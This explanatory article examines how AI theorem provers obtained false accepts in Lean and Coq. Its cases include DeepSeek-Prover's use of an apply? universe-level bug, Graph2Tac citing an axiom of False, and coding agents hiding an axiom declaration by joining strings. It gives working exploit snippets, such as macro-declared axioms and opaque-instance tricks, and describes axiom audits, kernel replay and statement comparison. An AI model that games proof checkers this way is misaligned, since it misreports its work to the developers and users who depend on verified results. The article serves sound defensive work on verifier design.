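`calc` chains equations. The first and last are true because converting a natural number to a cardinal and back returns the same number. The middle one is the original claim in another form, and `apply?` closes it. To apply `Cardinal.toNat` to `n`, Lean has to treat `n` as a cardinal at some universe level, and nothing in the theorem determines which. Aaron Liu, another participant, explained that Lean turns this open level into a level variable after elaborating the proof. The statement mentions only natural numbers, so the variable causes the same universe error as in Morrison's example, and Lean drops the message for the same reason.

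The conversion to cardinals therefore does not help prove the claim, which `apply?` leaves unproved with or without it. Without the conversion, Lean would print the sorry warning and the verifier would reject the proof. In the miniF2F proof, the open level came from `Type*`, Mathlib notation for a type at an unspecified level.

The evidence is weaker for `putnam_2007_b4` than for the other two. Zhu could not run the proof as printed because its indentation was wrong, and suggested that the indentation might have changed when Ren and colleagues typeset it. Zhu judged from the proof's form that it used the same bug. Monticone found that a rewriting step before the `apply?` failed, and the participants did not establish why DeepSeek's verifier had missed that error.

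### Checks that passed and failed

Zhu, Morrison and other participants ran the usual checks on these proofs, or on the short versions of them, in Lean 4.9.0:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Editor (VS Code) | No error, no sorry warning |
| `lake build`, Lean's standard build command | Success, exit code 0 |
| REPL in command mode | No error, no sorry warning |
| `lean4checker` | Success, exit code 0 |
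| `#print axioms` | Error: unknown constant |
| Lean autograder | Failure: declaration not found in submission |

Even `lake build --wfail`, which fails on any warning, succeeded on the proof of `False`. The first three checks all pass because they rely on the elaborator's messages, and the elaborator printed none that would make them fail.

`lean4checker` passes for a different reason, because the false theorem is not in the compiled file and every declaration it rechecks is valid. Kernel rechecking would not have caught this problem by itself, although Lean users generally regard it as stronger than reading warnings. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, called `lean4checker` the gold standard in general and still recommended it to DeepSeek for catching other errors.

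The two checks that fail the proof both look for the theorem by name. Because there is no theorem to examine, `#print axioms` reports an error and does not list `sorryAx`. A script that only searched the output for `sorryAx` would accept the proof. Rute therefore asked DeepSeek to confirm that the command lists axioms and that they are only the three standard ones. The autograder, which Rob Lewis wrote to mark students' Lean homework, looks in the submission for each theorem of a reference file, and it reported that this one was missing.

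A token scan for `apply?` would also have rejected all three proofs. *LeanTree* (2025), which presents a tool for proof search in Lean, bans the tactic by default. The ban has a small drawback, since `apply?` sometimes finds a complete proof.

### The fixes in Lean 4.13 and 4.20

Lean's developers had removed the form of the bug that DeepSeek's proofs depended on before anyone reported it. RexWang, a participant in the discussion, tested several versions and found that the bug affected Lean up to 4.12.0. Zhu identified the change that removed it in 4.13.0. The developers had moved the universe check later and let elaboration continue after the error, so the theorem enters the environment and Lean prints the sorry warning. Nobody in the discussion knew of an earlier report, so the change may have fixed the bug by accident.

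The change left `apply?` itself as it was. On 3 May Zhu found another error that could disappear in the same way, in the current stable version as well as in the nightly builds:

```lean
partial def g :
  have : False := by apply?
  False := g
```

This declares `g` to be an element of `False` and defines it as itself. Lean should have reported that `g` is not a function, as `partial` requires, and warned about the placeholder, but it did neither. Zhu filed a report, and Morrison announced on 5 May that the developers had fixed the problem and would include the fix in 4.20.0-rc3, a test release of the next version. This probably explains why accounts of the case differ. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a paper on errors in Lean benchmarks, gives the affected versions as those before 4.20.0. That is right for the bug in general, but DeepSeek's three proofs needed 4.12.0 or earlier.

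Poiroux remarked that the discussion would never have happened if DeepSeek had used Lean 4.15.0. But upgrading was not simple, because DeepSeek worked with its own copy of Mathlib and a modified REPL, both fixed to 4.9.0, and its models had learned lemma names from that period. When RexWang ran the released miniF2F proofs in Lean 4.19.0, 73 failed. Seven of these passed after he raised a recursion limit, and most of the others had failed because Mathlib had since renamed a lemma. A team that changed versions during training would have had to translate its data or lose many genuine proofs.

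### How many results were false

DeepSeek released 439 miniF2F proofs, 217 for the test half and 222 for the validation half. RexWang ran `#print axioms` on them in Lean 4.9.0 and reported that all passed except the one containing `apply?`. David Xu ran the same check and found a second failure, `mathd_numbertheory_221`, but that proof needs nearly 18 gigabytes of memory and his laptop had run out. GasStationManager, the developer of SafeVerify, a checker that compares a submission with a reference file, had the same trouble with it. The proof passed on a larger machine. Three people using two tools therefore agreed that only one proof in the file had been wrongly accepted.

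This had almost no effect on the paper's main miniF2F result. The false proof was in the validation half, and the 88.9 percent that Ren and colleagues report in their abstract is for the test half.

The 49 PutnamBench solutions took longer to check because DeepSeek had not published them. George Tsoukalas, who maintains the benchmark, obtained them from the company and ran SafeVerify on them. On 3 June he reported that all 49 had passed. He also compared the benchmark's formal statements with the original problems and found slight mistakes in two that made them much easier than intended. After DeepSeek received the corrected statements, the count fell to 47 of 657. Tsoukalas still considered the result a record by a wide margin.

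The false accepts on PutnamBench were therefore among the 13 additional solutions from the 7B model. Zhu strongly suspected that every 7B proof with `Cardinal.toNat` had the same fault, but nobody in the thread could check the unpublished ones. In 2026, Vamshi and Yang found another such proof in the released model's attempt at a different Putnam problem.

### The revised paper

DeepSeek updated the paper in July 2025, and readers of Jiang's thread compared the two versions in early August. According to GasStationManager, DeepSeek acknowledges in the new version that the 7B model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. DeepSeek adds that this behaviour is "noticeably absent" from the 671B model's output. In the first version, Ren and colleagues had used the same phrase about the cardinal-number lemmas, so what they described then as a mathematical skill now appears as a way of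 getting past the verifier.

The revision also mentions a different kind of undeserved success. The model proved a theorem from CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, by using a contradiction among the theorem's hypotheses. *Prover Agent* (2025), which describes a later system, explains that it took its DeepSeek baseline from the revised paper because the revision had corrected the `apply?` results.

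The third false proof disappeared from the file of miniF2F solutions. In the table of problems solved by the 671B model, one row for the validation half fell from 18 out of 18 to 17 out of 18. GasStationManager took this as evidence that the 671B model had written the false proof, which would contradict the claim that only the small model used the bug.

Another possibility is that a 7B prover wrote the false proof, even though the table in the first version of the paper appears under the name of the 671B model. The table lists 222 solved validation problems, 220 from the curriculum stage of training and two from later attempts by the 671B model. Those two were from the AIME, a school competition, so the false proof was among the 220. Elsewhere Ren and colleagues credit a 90.2 percent solve rate, which is 220 out of 244, to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, working with a 7B prover. DeepSeek-V3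 divided a problem into smaller lemmas, and the 7B prover tried to prove each one.

The pipeline accepted the proof during training as well as in the final evaluation, whichever model wrote it. The curriculum stage used expert iteration, so by Ren and colleagues' description a validation proof accepted there would have become a training example, although they do not list the contents of their data.

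### Did training find the exploit?

The participants in Jiang's thread disagreed about whether the model had learned to use the bug or had found it by chance. On 1 May Rute wrote that the miniF2F proof was probably an example of an AI system finding and exploiting a bug in Lean. Patrick Massot asked him to stick to the facts. Zhu thought at the time that the bug's appearance was a coincidence. Rute also raised an objection to his own view: `apply?` can close any goal, so a model that had learned the trick should have used it everywhere, but it appeared in only one of 439 miniF2F proofs. Leni Aniva suggested that DeepSeek had not trained the model long enough for the habit to become dominant. Rute then apologised for being too sensational.

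Zhu changed position the next day, after working out what `Cardinal.toNat` did. The 7B model had used it "completely out of the blue", and it is one of the things that make Lean 4.9.0 omit the `sorry` warning. Zhu now thought the model had discovered and exploited the bug, and withdrew much of the earlier argument.

The mechanism also resolves Rute's objection. `apply?` alone earned no reward, because Lean 4.9.0 printed the sorry warning for it. Only proofs that combined it with an open universe level earned a reward, and a model would rarely write both by chance. When it did, GRPO would make the whole proof more likely, including the roundabout steps involving cardinals. This effect would be strongest on theorems that the model could not otherwise prove. The models could legitimately solve most miniF2F problems but few Putnam problems, which fits the finding of one known case in miniF2F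 and several on PutnamBench.

Two other facts support the same conclusion. V1.5 had the same verifier, yet Huajian Xin had not seen `apply?` in its proofs. Ren and colleagues had also noticed that the small model frequently used the cardinal-number lemmas before they knew what the lemmas did.

The habit could also have started by accident. Some Putnam problems ask for the size of a finite set, so a lemma about cardinals is a reasonable thing to try. A model could write one, get stuck, fall back on `apply?` and receive a reward. The model may well have found the first such proof this way, and training would then explain why more followed. Counts of `Cardinal.toNat` and `apply?` in the model's output at successive stages of training would test this, but the participants had no such data.

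It is less clear which part of training was responsible. The heading in the first version of the paper attributes the exploit to reinforcement learning, and *LeanTree* similarly suggests that the 7B model learned to exploit `apply?` while the 671B model did not. But the 7B model also learned from proofs collected at the curriculum stage, which could have taught it the exploit before reinforcement learning began. The false miniF2F proof shows that the verifier accepted at least one such proof at that stage.

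GasStationManager expected any model trained by reinforcement learning to keep using an exploit once it had found one, because nothing in the reward indicates that the proof is wrong. He recommended that laboratories use the safest available proof checking during training, even though it is slower. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* goes further, concluding that provers will find any loophole in verification that increases their reward. Three proofs from one family of models are weak evidence for such a general claim, but they do show that training can reward the use of a complicated loophole.

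### An interface bug or a soundness bug

The other dispute was over what to call the fault in Lean. Rute had first described it as a soundness bug, and Massot objected that the term has a precise meaning. A proof assistant is unsound if its kernel accepts a proof of a false statement. Here the kernel never received such a proof, so Morrison called the fault a user-interface bug, in which Lean dropped an error message, and pointed out that nobody could use the apparent proof of `False` to prove anything else. Morrison compared it to a file that redefines the keyword `theorem` to do nothing. Lean would accept any "theorem" written after that without adding it to the environment.

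Morrison did not think the bug was minor, since Lean had appeared to accept a text that proved `False`. But Morrison thought that an AI pipeline, like a program that marks homework, has to check for itself, after running the proof, that the theorem exists. Massot also mainly blamed DeepSeek's pipeline, which had never confirmed that the kernel accepted the proof.

Rute agreed that the kernel was sound but thought the comparison understated the problem. The DeepSeek proofs used standard tactics inside an ordinary proof, without redefining any syntax, and they passed the editor, the build and `lean4checker`. Rute estimated that 99 percent of Lean users do not check their proofs externally. Zhu accepted that the kernel does not distinguish between the two cases, but noted that the DeepSeek proof looked harmless to a reader and passed automated tests.

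By the usual definition, Morrison and Massot were right about the name. But their reason for thinking the bug did limited harm applies mainly to people who use their own theorems in later proofs. A mathematician who cited `f` in a later proof would get an error immediately. A training pipeline scores each proof separately and never cites it again, so it would not trigger that error unless someone had added a line to look for the theorem. Zhu noted that `#check` followed by the theorem's name would have caught this bug. Rute doubted that AI developers would add such tests on their own, and asked Lean's developers to provide a robust, easy-to-use checker.

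## Axioms declared by the prover or already present in the file

Neither Lean nor Coq warns about declared axioms, so a file whose proof cites one compiles with an empty log. A pipeline that checks only for errors and sorry warnings gives that proof the full reward. This does not depend on a bug, unlike DeepSeek's false proofs, which passed because a bug in Lean suppressed a warning.

### Graph2Tac and an axiom of False

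An early published case appears in *Graph2Tac* (2024), a paper by Jason Rute and his colleagues on a theorem prover for Coq. The prover predicts the next tactic in a proof and the lemmas to use with it, and a search procedure tries its suggestions until no goals remain. The team trained it to imitate existing Coq proofs, without reinforcement learning. They tested it on whole packages excluded from training, with up to 500 theorems per package and five minutes per theorem.

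After running this benchmark, the team discovered that three of the test packages contained inconsistent axioms. The one with the largest effect was in a library called `tlc`:

```coq
Axiom skip_axiom : False.
```

The main version of the prover used `skip_axiom` to prove 192 of the 500 `tlc` theorems, or 38.4 percent. Since False implies everything, these proofs say nothing about whether the theorems are true. The packages `hott` and `haskell` had axioms that are harder to recognise:

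```coq
Inductive No_Empty_for_admitted := .
Axiom No_Empty_admitted : No_Empty_for_admitted.

Definition undefined {a : Type} : a. Admitted.
```

The first two lines, from `hott`, define an empty type and then declare that it has an element. The last line, from `haskell`, is Coq's equivalent of `sorryAx`, since it yields an element of any type, including any proposition. Neither package declares an axiom whose statement is literally `False`, so a search for such axioms would find only the one in `tlc`.

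*Graph2Tac* lists how often each version of the prover used these axioms:

| Package | Axiom | Main version | Version that also reads names | Version without training on definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tlc` | `skip_axiom` | 192 (38.4%) | 5 (1.0%) | 25 (5.0%) |
| `hott` | `No_Empty_admitted` | 9 (1.8%) | none listed | none listed |
| `haskell` | `undefined` | 3 (1.7%) | 8 (4.6%) | 13 (7.5%) |

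The main version used `skip_axiom` far more often than the version that uses names, and the training data may be the reason. One of the training packages, `quickchick`, has its own axiom of False, named `ignore_generator_proofs`, which people had used in the training proofs. Graph2Tac represents each definition by a list of numbers computed from its structure. The main version ignores names, so two definitions with the same structure get the same numbers. Its representation of `skip_axiom` would therefore have been much like that of `ignore_generator_proofs`, while the other version could distinguish the two by name. This explanation is an inference from the design, and the team did not test it.

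The team left `tlc` out of the paper's main plots. In an appendix, they plotted the `tlc` results for all 500 theorems and again for only those that no solver had proved with `skip_axiom`. They were impressed that the model had discovered the axiom, but noted that it distorted the comparison between versions, because it accounted for most of the main version's large lead on `tlc` over the version with names. They kept `haskell` in the main plots, where the main version had used `undefined` in only three proofs.

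Graph2Tac was trained to imitate human proofs and was not rewarded for using `skip_axiom`. Its search stopped at any proof that Coq accepted. A prover trained by reinforcement learning on the same package would have earned a reward for each of the 192 proofs, and so would have learned to use the axiom more often. Running `Print Assumptions` on each finished proof would have identified all 192.

### A declared axiom in Lean and Coq

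Graph2Tac could only use axioms that were already there. A language model that writes whole files can declare its own. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, has been open since 1742. In Lean, with Mathlib imported, three declarations are enough to "prove" it:

```lean
def Goldbach : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 4 ≤ n → Even n →
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n = p + q

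axiom key_fact : Goldbach

theorem goldbach : Goldbach := key_fact
```

The definition states the conjecture without claiming that it holds. The axiom claims it, and the theorem cites the axiom. Given the same definition in Coq, the rest is:

```coq
Axiom key_fact : Goldbach.

Theorem goldbach : Goldbach.
Proof. exact key_fact. Qed.
```

Both files compile without errors or warnings. The Coq proof ends in `Qed`, so a rule against `Admitted` does not exclude it. `lean4checker` accepts the Lean file because an axiom is a valid declaration and the theorem follows from it. Only the list of axioms reveals the problem. Coq's `Print Assumptions goldbach` prints `key_fact` together with its statement. Lean's `#print axioms goldbach` prints only the name, so the user has to run `#check key_fact` to see its statement.

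A model could instead declare an axiom of False, as in `tlc`. This is more dangerous during training because `axiom cheat : False` followed by `cheat.elim` works on every problem, so every false accept reinforces the same few words, whereas an axiom that restates the theorem has to change each time. But an axiom of False is easier to recognise. The axiom `key_fact` may even be true, so no program can reject it as inconsistent.

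Lean processes a file from top to bottom, so an axiom has to come before the theorem that cites it. If the pipeline writes the theorem statement and the model supplies only what follows, the model cannot use the `axiom` keyword to declare an axiom for that theorem. This protection is incomplete because a tactic can add declarations while it runs. For example, Lean's own `native_decide`, which settles a goal by running compiled code, adds an axiom each time.

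### Axioms in problem files and imports

Graph2Tac's proofs cited by name an axiom already declared in the library, as they would cite any lemma. A search of the model's output for `axiom` would therefore have found nothing, even if the prover had worked in Lean. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* calls this problem axiom injection and recommends that evaluation pipelines forbid axioms both in problem files and in every module those files import.

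One of its examples of such an axiom is about real numbers:

```lean
axiom sol_prop {a : ℝ} (ha : -1 < a) : -1 < -a / (1 + a)
```

The paper's automated checker classifies this under "unsound axioms", but the statement is true. Since 1 + a is positive, multiplying both sides by it gives −1 − a < −a. The person or model that wrote the file probably meant to skip a routine step. The axiom still makes the benchmark unreliable, because a prover that cites `sol_prop` gets credit for a step it did not prove, and if the problem asks for exactly this inequality, nothing is left to prove. The survey found declared axioms of this kind only in ProverBench, which DeepSeek released with its V2 prover.

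Statements that end in `sorry` cause a similar problem. *FormalQualBench*, a benchmark of theorems at the level of a PhD qualifying exam, keeps each problem in its own module with `by sorry` in place of the proof. If a pipeline let a submission import the module for its own problem, the prover could cite the unproved theorem as a lemma. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* describes such a statement as an axiom in the environment. Strictly, it is a theorem that depends on `sorryAx`, so an axiom audit reports that name. Lean prints no warning for the proof that cites it, as with any unfinished lemma.

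The paper suggests two ways to avoid this risk when writing problem files. One is to define the problem as a proposition, as with `Goldbach` above, and leave the prover to write a theorem of that type. The other is to use the keyword `proof_wanted`, which checks that a statement is well formed but does not add it to the environment, so no later proof can cite it.

An axiom already in the problem file needs different handling from one that the model declares. A pipeline can reject a proof that declares its own axiom, and the model can try again. But if the theorem's statement uses a constant that the benchmark introduced with `axiom`, every correct proof depends on that axiom. A strict audit rejects them all, so the model gets no reward for solving the problem. Someone has to repair the file or allow that axiom.

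*LeanParanoia*, a configurable checker for Lean proofs, has an option to save time on large imports by trusting modules with a given name prefix and not verifying them. Its documentation gives as examples Mathlib and Lean's standard library, which many people have reviewed. Using the option for a benchmark's own files would recreate the conditions of the `tlc` case.

### Hiding the keyword

When the model writes the axiom itself, a token scan for `axiom` catches a plain declaration. A scan for lines that begin with `axiom` misses `private axiom cheat : False`, because Lean allows the usual modifiers in front of an axiom, as the Lean Language Reference explains. Searching for the whole word anywhere in the file fixes that. But a Lean file can also contain a program that builds an axiom declaration and adds it to the environment, and a whole-word search for `axiom` does not match `axiomDecl`,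 Lean's internal name for such a declaration. In Coq, a scan has to include `Parameter` and `Conjecture` as well as `Axiom`, and it would still miss the `undefined` of the `haskell` package, which contains none of these words.

*AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), which describes a cloud service for checking and editing Lean proofs, gives a test case that declares an axiom through a Lean macro. (The first author is Jimmy Xin of the company Axiom Math, not Huajian Xin of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5.) The test file defines a new command, `totally_safe_decl`, with the same grammar as an axiom declaration. A macro replaces the command's keyword with `axiom` and relabels that piece of the syntax tree as an axiom declaration. The file uses the command to declare `hello_world : False`, defines a tactic, `fake_simp`, that closes a goal with `hello_world`, and then "proves" that 1 = 2.

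A shorter macro has much the same effect:

```lean
macro "safe_decl " n:ident " : " t:term : command =>
  `(axiom $n : $t)

safe_decl hello_world : False

theorem one_eq_two : 1 = 2 := hello_world.elim
```

The word `axiom` appears in the macro's definition but not in the line that declares `hello_world`. The same is true of AXLE's test file. A scan of the whole file for the word would reject both examples. It would miss such an axiom only if the macro were in an imported file or the author had disguised the word.

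An AI system has already done the latter. AXLE's developers report that Math Inc, the company that maintains FormalQualBench, received solutions from two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode, that built without errors but relied on similar workarounds. One submission for the Banach–Stone theorem, a result in functional analysis, joined the strings `"ax"` and `"iom"` and had Lean process the result as a command. The command declared an axiom that closed the goal, although the keyword appeared nowhere in the file. This happened in an evaluation, so it doesn't show that a training reward taught either agent the trick, but it does mean that developers can't dismiss the AXLE macro as contrived.

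AXLE's developers report that the service's strict check, `verify_proof`, rejects both the macro and the joined strings, and that it reports `hello_world` in the test file as an axiom outside the permitted set. Disguising the keyword does not help because Lean expands macros before it elaborates a declaration, so the kernel receives an ordinary axiom and the environment records it as one. The audit checks the proof term instead of the source text, and the proof term for 1 = 2 must contain `hello_world` because nothing else in the file yields a proof of False.

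A pipeline should list the axioms it permits instead of those it forbids, because a list of forbidden names would have to anticipate every name a model might choose. If the axiom `hello_world` were renamed to something reassuring, it would still not be on the list of permitted axioms.

### Opaque declarations

*Definitions*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, describes another keyword, `opaque`, which introduces a constant whose value other proofs cannot use. The kernel may normally replace a defined constant with its definition while checking a term, but it never does so for an `opaque` constant. After declaring `opaque secret : Nat := 7`, a user can rely on `secret` being a natural number but cannot prove that it equals 7.

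Unlike an axiom, an opaque constant must have a type with at least one element. The author either writes a body, which Lean checks like any other definition, or leaves it out. In the latter case Lean looks for a registered proof that the type has an element, an instance of the class `Inhabited` or, failing that, `Nonempty`, and uses it to fill in the body. The results for False are:

```lean
opaque cheat₁ : False            -- error: no instance found
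opaque cheat₂ : False := sorry   -- accepted, with the sorry warning
```

Because of this condition, the developers state that opaque declarations do not risk making Lean inconsistent. On its own, `opaque` cannot prove a false statement, or a true one for which nobody has supplied a proof. A type can have elements and still fail the condition, because Lean looks only for a registered instance. For example, lean-ja, a Japanese collection of Lean examples, defines a structure that holds a single string and then declares an opaque constant of that type. Lean reports an error because the file has not registered an instance for the structure, even though values of that type exist.

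Ordinary Lean programs can contain opaque constants even if nobody has written the `opaque` keyword. Lean requires recursive functions to terminate unless they are marked `partial`, and the kernel treats partial functions as opaque. Lean also requires evidence that a partial function's type has at least one member. Otherwise, a function declared to return a proof of False could simply call itself, making the logic inconsistent. In a 2022 answer on the Lean forum, Henrik Böving named partial functions and links to code in other languages as the main uses of opaque constants. A pipeline that banned all opaque constants would therefore reject harmless programs.

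The risk for a reward pipeline is a checker that does not look inside the body. The missing proof can be one step further away than in `cheat₂`:

```lean
instance : Inhabited False where
  default := sorry

opaque cheat : False

theorem one_eq_two : 1 = 2 := cheat.elim
```

As with an unfinished lemma, Lean prints the sorry warning only for the instance, so a proof that imports the instance compiles without that warning. A home-made audit of `one_eq_two` might stop at `cheat` because Lean does not classify it as an axiom, and then report that the theorem depends on no axioms. An audit that also follows the body of `cheat` finds the instance and, through it, `sorryAx`. Following the body can also reveal a declared axiom.

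The pattern also occurs in honest code. The lean-ja page registers an `Inhabited` instance with `sorry` to assume, for a small experiment, that an otherwise unspecified type has an element. *LeanParanoia* inspects the bodies of opaque constants by default, but this can be turned off. Lean's `#print axioms` also examines these bodies.

Coq uses the word "opaque" more broadly. A theorem that ends in `Qed` is opaque, meaning that Coq has checked its proof and will not unfold it in later ones, so almost every finished theorem in a Coq library is opaque. Users can still read these proofs because, according to the Rocq manual, the `Print` command also displays opaque terms. The `Opaque` command tells Coq to stop unfolding an existing definition. Neither use lets an author introduce a constant without a body, but Coq has `Axiom` and `Parameter` for that.

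### Legitimate axioms

The Lean Language Reference gives two legitimate uses for extra axioms: exploring what follows from an idea before proving it, and adopting a principle of reasoning that Lean's type theory cannot otherwise express. Most of the axioms in the StatLean library similarly have a legitimate use, as stand-ins for known theorems. A reader who knows about them still learns that the library's results follow from those theorems.

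Even a carefully chosen axiom can be inconsistent. The reference gives an example from functional programming. Suppose `f` is a function on lists that works for every type of element, such as reversing a list or dropping its first entry. In many languages `f` cannot inspect the elements, so applying another function `g` to each element before running `f` gives the same result as applying it after. Programmers rely on this principle, and someone might reasonably declare it as an axiom.

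In Lean, the axiom and the law of excluded middle together lead to a contradiction, though neither looks suspicious by itself. The law of excluded middle allows a function `f` that returns the empty list if the elements are natural numbers and otherwise returns its input unchanged. Suppose a list has one element that is not a number, and `g` turns any element into 42. If `g` is applied first, `f` receives a list of numbers and returns the empty list. If `f` is applied first, the list stays the same, and `g` then produces a list containing 42. The axiom implies that these two results are equal, which is false, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

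A training reward has to exclude extra axioms, even though some of them are legitimate. When a mathematician openly assumes a theorem, other people judge whether it is true and whether it leaves enough to prove. Nobody makes that judgement in a training pipeline, where the model would choose its own axioms and could simply assume the theorem it was asked to prove. The drawback of excluding every extra axiom is that a proof that honestly reduces a hard theorem to a known one gets no reward.

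A pipeline can avoid part of this drawback by deciding in advance which results a proof may assume. LeanParanoia takes a list of allowed axioms, which defaults to the three standard ones. *FormalQualBench* has a similar list in its checker configuration and permits the same three. A developer who wants provers to assume, say, the central limit theorem could add its name to the list. The pipeline should then declare the axiom itself, in a fixed file that every proof imports. Otherwise, a model could declare `axiom central_limit_theorem : False` and pass. Lean rejects a second declaration of a name that an imported file already declares.

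The other way to assume a result openly is to make it a hypothesis of the theorem:

```lean
theorem goldbach_if (h : Goldbach) : Goldbach := h
```

This is a complete and correct proof that Goldbach's conjecture implies itself. The hypothesis `h` is part of the theorem statement, not an axiom, so it does not appear in any axiom list, and the proof passes the audit.

A clean axiom list can accompany a result much weaker than advertised. The industry site PostQuantum examined a package from AIX Global Innovations, which claimed Lean proofs about several Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. The company emphasised that `#print axioms` reported neither `sorryAx` nor any axiom of its own for its final theorems. PostQuantum called this "true and irrelevant", because the package's own audit table lists conditional and definitional results instead of the unconditional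 theorems that the paper claims. A prover that is allowed to edit the statement it has to prove could earn a reward in the same way, by adding the conclusion as a hypothesis. An axiom audit would accept the result, so the pipeline also has to compare the submitted statement with the original.

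## Axiom audits, replay and comparison since May 2025

A week after DeepSeek released its V2 prover, Rute (2025) asked Lean's developers in *A better Lean checker* for an official tool to check proofs from untrusted sources. The tool would recheck finished proofs with the kernel, find the axioms each theorem depends on, and compare the theorem with a trusted copy of its statement. Programs for all three tasks already existed, but Lean's developers did not maintain one that combined them.

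### How an axiom audit works

An axiom audit starts at the theorem and visits every constant in its statement and proof, then every constant that those constants use, until nothing new turns up. It collects the axioms it meets and compares them with a whitelist. In Python, the procedure looks like this:

```python
def audit(theorem, environment, allowed):
    to_visit, visited, axioms = [theorem], set(), set()
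    while to_visit:
        name = to_visit.pop(0)
        if name in visited:
            continue
        visited.add(name)
        if name not in environment:
            return "reject: missing declaration"
        entry = environment[name]
        if entry.kind == "axiom":
            axioms.add(name)
        to_visit += constants_in(entry.type)
        to_visit += constants_in(entry.body)   # nothing, for an axiom
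    return "accept" if axioms <= allowed else "reject: axiom not allowed"
```

The set `visited` keeps the program from examining a constant twice, which saves a lot of time when thousands of lemmas cite the same definition. The program reads types as well as proofs because a theorem's statement can mention a constant introduced with `axiom`. It also has to read the bodies of opaque declarations. Lean's own code has the same structure, with a recursive function that keeps a set of visited names and an array of axioms (*Lean.Util.CollectAxioms*, in Lean's programming documentation).

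Here is a file in which the second lemma is unfinished:

```lean
theorem left_part (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → p := by
  intro h
  exact h.left

theorem right_part (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q := by
  intro h
  sorry

theorem swap_and (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨right_part p q h, left_part p q h⟩
```

An audit of `swap_and` proceeds as follows. (The table leaves out a few constants that appear only in the arguments of `sorryAx`.)

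| Step | Constant | Kind | New constants to visit | Axioms so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `swap_and` | theorem | `And`, `And.intro`, `right_part`, `left_part` | none |
| 2 | `And` | type | none | none |
| 3 | `And.intro` | constructor | none | none |
| 4 | `right_part` | theorem | `sorryAx` | none |
| 5 | `left_part` | theorem | `And.left` | none |
| 6 | `sorryAx` | axiom | none | `sorryAx` |
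| 7 | `And.left` | projection | none | `sorryAx` |

The audit rejects `swap_and` because `sorryAx` is not on the whitelist. It would still reject `swap_and` if `right_part` were in an imported file or twenty lemmas further down the dependency chain.

Whitelists for provers usually contain only the three standard axioms. They leave out `Lean.ofReduceBool`, which marks proofs that ran compiled code through the tactic `native_decide`, because this axiom can hide others. Wieser (2025), in *Axioms used by csimp are not reported*, declared False as an axiom and used it to justify a rule that made the compiler replace one number with another. He then "proved" that 1 = 2 by running compiled code. Lean's list of axioms for the result contained `Lean.ofReduceBool` but not the axiom of False.

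Disallowing the compiler axiom also excludes some legitimate proofs. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) found that 11 of Kimina-Prover's published miniF2F solutions failed because they used it. The one he examined more closely used compiled code only to count the elements of a small set.

### The empty list in Lean 4.19

The audit reads proof terms without checking them, so it depends on having the right environment. On 2 May, Wieser (2025) suggested in *Checking axioms with leanchecker* that `lean4checker` should have an option to reject non-standard axioms. GasStationManager replied that his tool, SafeVerify, already did this. Thomas Zhu then objected that SafeVerify relied on Lean's axiom-listing code, which returned an empty list for a known example containing `sorry`.

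The theorem in that example also had a stray universe parameter. Lean 4.19 reported an error when it compiled the file, and the kernel had no record of the theorem. But `#print axioms` reported that the theorem did not depend on any axioms, which is also its output for a complete proof.

The fault came from a change that let Lean process several declarations at once. According to Lean's documentation, the elaborator now works with its own environment so that later declarations can refer to earlier ones before the kernel has finished with them. In Rute's thread, Zhu explained that the listing code silently skipped any constant that was in the elaborator's environment but not in the kernel's. In the example, it skipped the theorem itself, so the search ended before it reached the proof. Replacing the line that rejects a missing declaration with `continue` would create the same fault in the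 Python program above, which would then finish with an empty set of axioms and pass every whitelist.

Lean's developers have fixed the listing code, but the bug shows why a pipeline needs more than one check. DeepSeek's false proofs compiled without an error in Lean 4.9, although `#print axioms` failed on them. The Lean 4.19 example had a clean axiom list but did not compile. Requiring a clean build and a clean axiom list would have caught both cases, but Zhu worried that a future exploit might suppress the error message while the listing code skipped the theorem. To rule this out, a pipeline should require that the file compiles without errors, that the theorem is in the environment the kernel has accepted, and that the audit finds only permitted axioms.

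The audit must also run outside the generated file, because code in that file can change what an added `#print axioms` command does. Niels Voss, another participant in Rute's thread, pointed out that compiling a Lean file can run arbitrary code, which could modify the Lean installation. A safer pipeline compiles the file in isolation, then uses a separate program to load the result and search it.

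Mario Carneiro, who wrote a Lean version of the kernel called Lean4Lean, thought that the code that lists axioms was correct as long as the kernel would have built the same environment. Rebuilding the environment with the kernel ensures this.

### Replay through the kernel

`lean4checker` replays the declarations in a compiled `.olean` file by sending them through the kernel in a new process, where the tactics and macros that produced them are no longer running. With the `--fresh` option, it also replays the imports. Lean has included the program since version 4.28 under the name `leanchecker`.

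Replay can catch invalid proofs that an axiom audit misses. In the AXLE paper, Xin and colleagues give an example using a file from the test suite of `lean4checker`. The file uses an internal Lean function, with kernel checking switched off, to add a theorem named `false`, of type `False`, to the environment. The theorem's supposed proof is invalid but does not use a forbidden axiom, so an axiom audit finds nothing wrong. During replay, the kernel checks the declaration and rejects it.

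According to the Lean Language Reference, replay also protects against honest mistakes, such as bugs in how Lean processes proofs in parallel or handles imports. It does not protect against a damaged `.olean` file, because `lean4checker` assumes the file has the right format. An attacker could, for example, write a file with invalid pointers.

An axiom audit is still needed after replay, because the kernel accepts `sorryAx` and declared axioms again. `lean4checker` also has no record of which theorem the file is supposed to prove, so it cannot detect that one is missing.

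### Comparison with a reference statement

Some false accepts pass compilation, the axiom audit and replay together. Rute gave an example close to this one:

```lean
local instance : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩

theorem foo : 1 + 0 = 0 := rfl
```

The first line makes the plus sign mean multiplication for natural numbers. The theorem therefore states that 1 times 0 is 0, which is true, and Lean accepts the proof. Lean still prints the statement as `1 + 0 = 0`. The difference shows only in the stored term, which refers to the new instance instead of the usual one. A program can detect the difference by comparing this term with one from a file that the prover had no part in writing.

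Rob Lewis's autograder makes such a comparison. In Lean 4.9, it reported a missing declaration for the short proof of `False` based on DeepSeek's. In Lean 4.15, where the theorem enters the environment, it reported that the proof contained `sorry`, according to Zhu's thread. It rejected the proof in both versions because it started from the list of required theorems rather than the contents of the file.

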